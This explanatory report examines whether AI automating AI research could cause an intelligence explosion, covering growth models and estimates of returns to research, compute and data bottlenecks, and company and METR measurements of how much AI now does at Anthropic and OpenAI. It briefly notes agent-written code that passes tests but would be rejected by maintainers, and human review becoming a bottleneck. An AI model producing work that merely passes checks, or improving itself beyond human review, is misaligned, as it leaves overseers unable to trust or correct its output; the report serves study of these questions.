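In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Researchers now usually call this process recursive self-improvement.

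In the modern version of the argument, AI can speed up progress without being better than people at everything. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research and development into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can take over parts of each stage at different times.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this loop as a growing workforce. AI systems effectively add researchers, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it further. This workforce could be very large because software is easy to copy. If an AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's models, a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least a million top researchers, whereas such companies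 now employ thousands. At the current pace of efficiency improvements, the automated workforce would then grow another 100-fold within months or years. The number of US researchers took about seventy years to grow that much.

### Productivity, automation and acceleration

People often confuse three claims: that AI makes human researchers more productive, that it can replace them entirely, and that progress then keeps getting faster without new hardware. Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is about the third.

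Progress will keep accelerating only if the help that AI provides keeps growing. Suppose AI makes a research team ten times as productive overnight, but its help never improves after that. Suppose also that each doubling of the software's efficiency doubles the work needed for the same percentage gain. Progress is ten times as fast at first, but it returns to its old rate once the software has become ten times as efficient. This would take about a year if software had been improving 2.5-fold a year before the change.

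Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that Good's conclusion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of something other than researchers. Tadepalli (2026) shows in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that acceleration could also begin before full automation if AI took over the remaining human work quickly enough.

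### A model of the loop

Davidson, Eth and others use a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is usually 1 or less, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 0.5, four times as many researchers would only double the pace. The exponent β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling S halves the growth rate unless research effort increases.

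With only human researchers, a company has to keep hiring to maintain the same growth rate. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Research effort E then grows in proportion to software efficiency S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

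These examples assume that λ is 1. If r is 2, then β is 0.5 and each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so the next doubling takes about 29% less time. If r is 0.7, then β is about 1.43 and each doubling takes about 35% more time than the last. The table shows how these differences add up if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about 1,000-fold) |
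|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months |

Taken literally, the model with r = 2 reaches infinite efficiency after about 20.5 months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Something would stop the process first, but the model could still be accurate over a large range of improvement.

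The model also treats research effort as a simple quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. But the model includes only efficiency gains. Ord notes that AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, so the model may underestimate what is possible.

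### How large is r?

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from past research by people. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, and that staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing the doublings in efficiency by the doublings in staff gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

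| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running models, and other measures | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |

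Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Much of the uncertainty about r comes from measuring software efficiency. Estimates of its yearly growth for language models include 1.57-fold, from experiments with small models, and tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess when post-training is included. Dividing each growth rate by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r of about 0.5 for the first estimate and 2.7 for the second.

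Measuring research effort is also difficult. Companies have added computing power for experiments as well as staff, so an estimate based only on staff may attribute gains from extra chips to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues recommend averaging the growth of all research inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each. They don't have the spending figures, but assume that both inputs and efficiency triple each year, which gives an r of 1.

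### When AI can do only part of the work

Suppose AI makes 90% of the work of a research project ten times as fast and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of the original time, so it runs about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the project would be only ten times as fast, because people would still need the same amount of time for the other 10%.

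This limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. If people still had to do 1% of the work, the maximum speedup would be 100-fold. Researchers can also change how they work, for example by running many cheap tests instead of thinking about which one to run. The calculation above rules this out by assuming that every project needs fixed amounts of each kind of work. Tadepalli's model allows some substitution between tasks. Under its central assumption about how much substitution is possible, automating 90% of tasks with unlimited AI labour would allow up to about 370 times as much research, instead of ten times as much. That assumption comes from a model of the wider economy, and nobody has measured substitution between tasks in AI research.

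This model's results depend most on how quickly the human share shrinks. Tadepalli estimates the rate from METR's time horizons and the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This estimate may be too optimistic, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real research.

Acceleration without new hardware then requires AI to take over human tasks, and to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, both fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, progress is still limited by the tasks people must do, and if it only learns new tasks, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more of them. Tadepalli's central estimates meet both conditions, but only narrowly for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns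 against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are poor and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

Cunningham and colleagues ask a similar question about current AI, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, the loop keeps going only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think this fourfold figure is probably too high, but even that would be an increase of only 9% per point. They conclude that progress had not yet become self-sustaining, but the effect of each point was probably increasing.

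### Experiments need computing power

Researchers have to test their ideas, and they need chips to do it. If AI increased research labour a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for chips. The effect on progress depends on whether labour can substitute for computing power, for example by choosing better experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are easily interchangeable, the companies should have started using much more computing power per researcher.

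Two models fitted to the same 27 yearly observations gave opposite results. The first includes only the total computing power available for research. It gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the relative price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6% in computing power per researcher. With any value above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of chips, so an intelligence explosion would still depend on whether r is greater than 1.

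The second model uses the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. The estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that more researchers add nothing without more large experiments. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. If they did, human researchers could cause an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

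The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting it wrong would matter little, but changes over time could badly distort the second model's results.

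Between these extremes, labour and computing power could each contribute a fixed share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes this for research in general and sets labour's share at 70%, based on US research spending. Progress then accelerates if 0.7 × r > 1, which requires r to exceed about 1.43. In the table, only the central estimate for language models is that high. AI research probably relies more on computing than research in general does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With that share, r would have to exceed about 3.

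Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments over time. This helps if an experiment only has to reach a fixed level of performance, but not if it has to use a fixed fraction of the computing power that goes into the leading model, because the chips can then run no more experiments than before.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a run a thousandth the size of the full model is informative enough, a company can do a thousand times as many. Scaling laws already allow some extrapolation from small runs, and the Delphi forecast held over a 300-fold increase in compute. But a one-time improvement would only raise the limit. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

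### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements may help little without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, chiefly the switch to transformers. Tadepalli calculates from their work that changes independent of scale improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. If only those gains counted, r would be about 0.1.

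That figure is too pessimistic for a company that already has a large cluster. A new design that works best in large runs would help it even if the cluster never grew. Cunningham and colleagues add that past researchers had good reason to look for methods suited to large runs, because they expected more computing power every year. If hardware stopped growing, AI researchers could instead look for methods that make better use of existing chips, though nobody knows how many such methods there are.

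### Running out of ideas and data

Each idea can be found only once. Removing duplicated text from training data, for example, was an easy improvement that developers cannot repeat. Some techniques also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's peak speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

AI agents may exhaust the easy ideas especially quickly. METR measured how much they could speed up the training of a small GPT model on a given budget. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People who worked on the same problem estimated that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The result comes from one agent run on one task, but it suggests that many automated researchers could produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, rather than continuous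 acceleration.

New kinds of research can also open up, as reinforcement learning for reasoning did in 2024. The historical estimates of r include such discoveries, but we cannot tell from them whether more will arrive in time.

Training data could become another limit. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems reduces the need for such text in maths and programming. It could do the same in AI research, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether the model improves. Biology is harder because many answers require slow laboratory experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think progress might accelerate in AI research, maths and programming but be much slower elsewhere.

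### How long each round takes

A better model cannot help with research until its developers have trained it, which can take three months or more. The growth model ignores this delay and treats improvement as continuous. Ord shows that if each round of the loop takes some minimum time, capability cannot become infinite by any fixed date, however much each round improves it.

A minimum training time rules out the infinite peak in the equations, but progress could still be fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense. If each round took three months, and the four rounds in a year multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total gain would be about 1,000-fold.

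Developers can also shorten each round by improving an existing model through post-training instead of starting again, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability in a shorter training run. Eth and Davidson argue that automated researchers might keep reducing training time as they improve the software. Ord expects training time to reach some practical minimum.

### Chip design and chip production

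AI could also speed up its own progress by making computers faster. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI took over this work. If the first doubling in speed took two years, the AI researchers would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years in total, the speed would become infinite. Ord, who describes the example, notes that real chips have needed more and more research and investment to improve, and that a new generation takes time to manufacture.

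The delay depends on what AI improves. A software improvement can go into use almost immediately, but a better design for an existing manufacturing process still has to be produced and installed, which can take years at the scale AI companies need. A new manufacturing process may also require new equipment, and a large increase in output requires more factories and power. AI can speed up the research and planning for all of these, but construction would remain slow for longer.

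Better models also bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips for training, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already operating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects rapid technological progress to eventually speed up industrial growth as a whole, which would presumably include building chip factories and power plants.

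An r below 1 limits progress much less when hardware is growing. Suppose AI does all the research, r is 0.7, and research effort is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips. With a fixed number of chips, progress gradually slows. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, software efficiency eventually doubles r/(1 − r), or about 2.3, times as often as computing capacity. Software efficiency then grows about ninefold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's best guess for current progress. That growth could continue only as long as chip production kept up.

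## How much of the work of building AI do AI systems do now?

At the leading companies, AI systems write most of the code and do a growing share of the experimental work, while people still choose what to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two- to four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. Both companies were assessing their own systems, and AI models did part of the grading.

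### What the work consists of

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up the computing systems and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, uses Epoch AI's finer division of the work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Suppose a researcher thinks a different mix of training text would make the next model better at maths. Someone has to decide that the idea deserves scarce chips and design a fair test. Someone then writes the code that prepares the text, trains several small models on it and watches the runs for faults. Finally, someone compares the results with those from the old mix and persuades colleagues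 to use the new one in the main training run. A mistake in any phase can waste the work in the others.

### Code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (added to its shared codebase). The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic counted the lines merged for production use and checked how many its records attribute to Claude. Those records have gaps, and other automatic tools wrote some of the code, so people typed only part of the remainder. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

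Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the latest figure, which comes from an October securities filing and was reported by the news site Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. AI generated about half of Google's new code, according to a 2026 figure from its parent company that Chan and colleagues cite in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

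Anthropic's staff disagree about how good Claude's code is. Many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Claude also reviews proposed changes before engineers merge them. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People still review code too, but Claude writes it faster than they can read it, so human review has become a bottleneck.

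Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years.

### Infrastructure and training runs

Agents are good at finding out why something has broken. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

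OpenAI has seen signs of the same strength in how its staff ask for help. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people now ask those questions.

The agents' success varies widely between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for August to mid-October. Without human help, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for users (inference and serving code).

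### Experiments

Anthropic gives each new model the same test of experimental work. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

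The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have already spent years optimising the code for large training runs, so the figure does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The test is more useful for comparing models, since all of them start from the same code. It leaves out the harder parts of research, because Anthropic sets the goal and a program can measure success exactly.

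A second experiment gave agents more freedom. The problem, from AI safety research, was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap a method recovered between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap.

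Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another. They worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. The two people would have worked about 80 hours between them in an ordinary week, so the agents had around ten times as much working time. That extra time is part of the attraction for a company, which can add agents much more easily than researchers.

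The result is limited because the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A problem with a precise score suits agents because they can try many ideas and keep whatever raises the score, but many research questions have no such score.

OpenAI's researchers are each running more experiments in their ordinary work. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025. Use of agents rose over the same period, but so did the company's supply of chips, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

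### Choosing directions

AI contributes least to deciding what to work on. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. Token share probably understates the agents' part in planning, because a good plan may take a paragraph while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. But Anthropic also reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

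OpenAI's interviews with its researchers gave similar results, with one exception. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes the interview results, which OpenAI published in November. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", or plausible-looking work of low quality. They credited people with the ideas OpenAI had sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

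### Estimates of the whole

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tries to combine the different kinds of work into one number, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the first result, which was that Claude "led" 26% of this work at Anthropic in August. The share had been below 1% in February.

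To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. In Anthropic's example, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to put it into use. The index gives more weight to tasks that take up more of people's working time, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Leading a task is a stricter standard than being used for it. In a 2025 Anthropic survey, staff already reported using Claude in 60% of their work, mostly to fix errors and understand existing code.

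OpenAI measures success on tasks that researchers have chosen to delegate. An AI classifier reads records of the agents' work, estimates how long each task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. The September post leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear. According to the post, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

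In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for frequent human intervention. It includes no success rate, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable a system has to be to qualify. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

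A second post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026) and published on 18 November, counts only tasks that agents completed without intervention. The first two rows of the table give OpenAI's estimates. The other two are rough calculations from the kind of curve METR uses for time horizons, drawn through the success rates at three and six hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
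| Unaided success, 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success | about 55 minutes | about 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 17 minutes |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which jobs agents do well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even with the same model. The success rate would understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder jobs as they got better.

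### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

These success rates are much lower than one would expect from benchmarks. The best public models have a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, more than ten times the October figure in the table. Naam argues that benchmark trends, and forecasts such as "AI 2027" that extend them, badly misrepresent what AI can do in real research.

Naam compared two horizons at 80% success for each company. He estimated one from the company's internal data, and the other is the horizon that models with the same scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have on METR's tasks. The second was 33 times as long as the first for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The horizons in the original "AI 2027" story were over 110 times as long as either company's internal horizon. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmark method gave 26.7 hours, which Naam puts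 at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon. That implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes, close to the rough estimates in the table. Like other critics of METR's tasks, he attributes the gap to benchmarks being weighted towards tidy work that a program can mark.

One of the three objections Naam records is that the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons. The 26.7-hour figure gives some reason to think so, because it is for 80% success, while METR's own measurements two months later reached 27 hours only at 50% success, where horizons are always longer. Part of the 133-fold gap therefore probably comes from converting index scores to time horizons.

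Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions, up from about 26% six months earlier. But Anthropic did not sort these sessions by how long the work would take a person, and a Claude model judged whether each one had succeeded without corrections, so the figure cannot be compared with OpenAI's. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less detail than OpenAI, and METR's assessment could not supply the missing detail because of Anthropic's redactions.

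The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a speedup that the hardware does not allow, or want a bug fixed in a system the agent cannot reach. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the horizon at 80% success. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours on possible tasks. Under METR's formula with k = 1, its 80% horizon on those tasks is two and a half hours. If 15% of all tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to less than 40 minutes. If 20% are impossible, the agent cannot reach 80% success at any task length.

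The comparison is even harder because researchers choose which work to delegate, and nobody knows how agents would do on the rest. The human times may also differ, because METR's come largely from people new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced staff, a task it rates at two hours could count as a day's work or more on METR's scale.

Naam is right that companies cannot give agents a day's work and expect them to finish it unsupervised. His claim that agents are improving far more slowly than forecast is less well supported. It rests on the change in OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October. In the table, that horizon barely changes between March and October, but the 50% horizon grows about 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% lengths lie well outside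 the range of the data. Still, the figures suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones.

### Why lines and tokens overstate progress

The most dramatic company figures measure how much the agents produce. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and over 45 times as much in the third quarter, according to the October filing. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In August, it did not yet believe that AI had made its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

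Redwood Research argued in 2025 that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers may be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. For example, an engineer who used to write 100 useful lines a day might still write them, while an agent adds 900 lines of minor tools and tests. The number of lines would rise tenfold and AI would write 90% of them, but the engineer's original job would take as long as before.

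Going by Anthropic's own numbers, Claude's code adds to human code as well as replacing some of it. If output per engineer rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Some of that 20% is unrecorded Claude code or the output of other tools. But most of the increase must be code that engineers would not have written by hand, and its value is unknown. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog similarly objects to measuring the share of work that AI does, because having AI changes what work a company takes on.

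Agent use has grown even faster than code. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly.

| OpenAI's research staff | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median use per day, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so 5.7 workdays come to about 46 hours, or nearly two agents running day and night for each researcher. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, because OpenAI gave the first as a total for its research organisation and the second as an average per researcher. It counts everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including project managers and people who build infrastructure.

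A tenth of OpenAI's researchers used more than $23,000 worth of AI a day, measured at the prices an outside customer would have paid rather than at OpenAI's own cost. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) mistakenly describes researchers as spending up to that amount. The dollar total can also rise without any more work getting done. OpenAI notes that researchers switched to more expensive models, and that the behaviour of the models and the software around them changed. An agent that works for six hours on an approach that fails adds as much to the total as one that solves a problem in six hours.

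Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. That increase doesn't mean the employee did 13 times as much legal work, and the researchers' figure needs the same caution.

OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents, which comes closer to measuring the agents' value. In a survey of 101 people, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power for three months of access. The choice was hypothetical, and people who have reorganised their work around a tool may miss it most in the first few months.

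### Better measures

In March 2026, before most of these figures came out, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 ways to track the automation of AI research and its effects. They argue that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and say little about choosing ideas, or about how well a model fits into a real company's work. Several of their proposals use information that companies already have:

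- Researchers' time. As agents take over coding, people should spend less time on it and more on checking results or setting directions.
- Headcount. A company that can replace researchers with AI may hire fewer of them for the same amount of research.
- Capital's share of research spending. If AI replaces labour, less of the budget should go to salaries and more to computing.
- The distribution of computing power. This would show, for example, how many chips run research agents and how many run experiments.

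None of these measures works alone, because capital's share also rises if a company buys more chips for ordinary experiments, and headcount can grow if the company simply has more money. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining measures. They also propose staff surveys and randomised trials that compare how people and AI perform on the same research tasks. To see whether people can still oversee the work, companies could record how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and check afterwards how many of its errors human review missed. Governments could collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry totals.

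Companies have since adopted parts of this list. In its November post, OpenAI compares spending on agents with the cost of human labour and tracks where researchers direct their effort. It found, for instance, that contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires and transfers. Anthropic's September measurements cover the share of work that Claude leads, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations check the figures, giving them about as much access to its internal data as its own risk teams have.

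## Has AI assistance made AI progress faster?

AI assistance has probably made AI progress faster, at least at Anthropic. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind that conclusion, and earlier studies of individual programmers gave mixed results.

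### From more output to better models

AI assistance speeds up progress only if researchers produce more, the extra output leads to more discoveries, and those discoveries make the next model better or available sooner. Some of the gain can be lost at each step.

People usually do the most valuable work first, so the work they add with AI's help tends to be worth less. Suppose a second batch of code is worth half as much as the first, a third batch a third as much, and so on. Eight batches would then be worth about 2.7 times as much as the first alone. Code can also pass its tests and still be unusable. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified.

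Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If the amount of useful research work done by people and AI together quadruples, while the computing power available for experiments stays on its previous trend, software improves 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. The exponent of 0.55 is an assumption, because Whitfill and Wu's data were inconclusive about how well research work can replace computing power.

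Models improve through larger training runs as well as better software. By Epoch AI's figures, software efficiency grows tenfold a year and training compute fourfold, so software supplies about 60% of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale. If software improves 2.1 times as fast and training compute grows as before, overall progress is about 1.7 times as fast (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.1). The table repeats this calculation for other increases in labour.

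| Increase in research labour | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4-fold | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 6-fold | 2.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 10-fold | 3.5 times | 2.5 times |

These figures describe the moment when the extra labour arrives, before faster research has used up the easier ideas.

### Do individual people work faster?

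In the best-known experiment, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

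That result applies to early-2025 tools and to programmers who already knew the code they were working on. METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer models. According to its February 2026 update, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the newer models probably do speed up programmers by a meaningful amount, but the method no longer gives a reliable figure.

Some programmers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk doing it without AI. AI therefore helped less with the remaining tasks, and the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggested. Many programmers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone finishes three tasks in the same three hours, timing each task separately records three hours for each and misses most of the gain. METR has since looked at other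 methods, such as using records of agents' work to put an upper limit on the time agents save.

Companies often ask their staff about the effect of AI assistance. In an Anthropic poll from earlier in 2026, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, relays lower figures from an older Anthropic document, with a median of twofold and a mean of over threefold among heavy users. By October, staff estimated an increase of about twelvefold in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji.

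Self-reports like these are weak evidence, since the programmers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Anthropic's records of merged code, which do not depend on anyone's impression, show an eightfold rise in code merged per person. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this rise implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done. His estimate allows for useful work rising much less than code output, but it does not show whether Anthropic's models improved any faster.

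### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the models themselves. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

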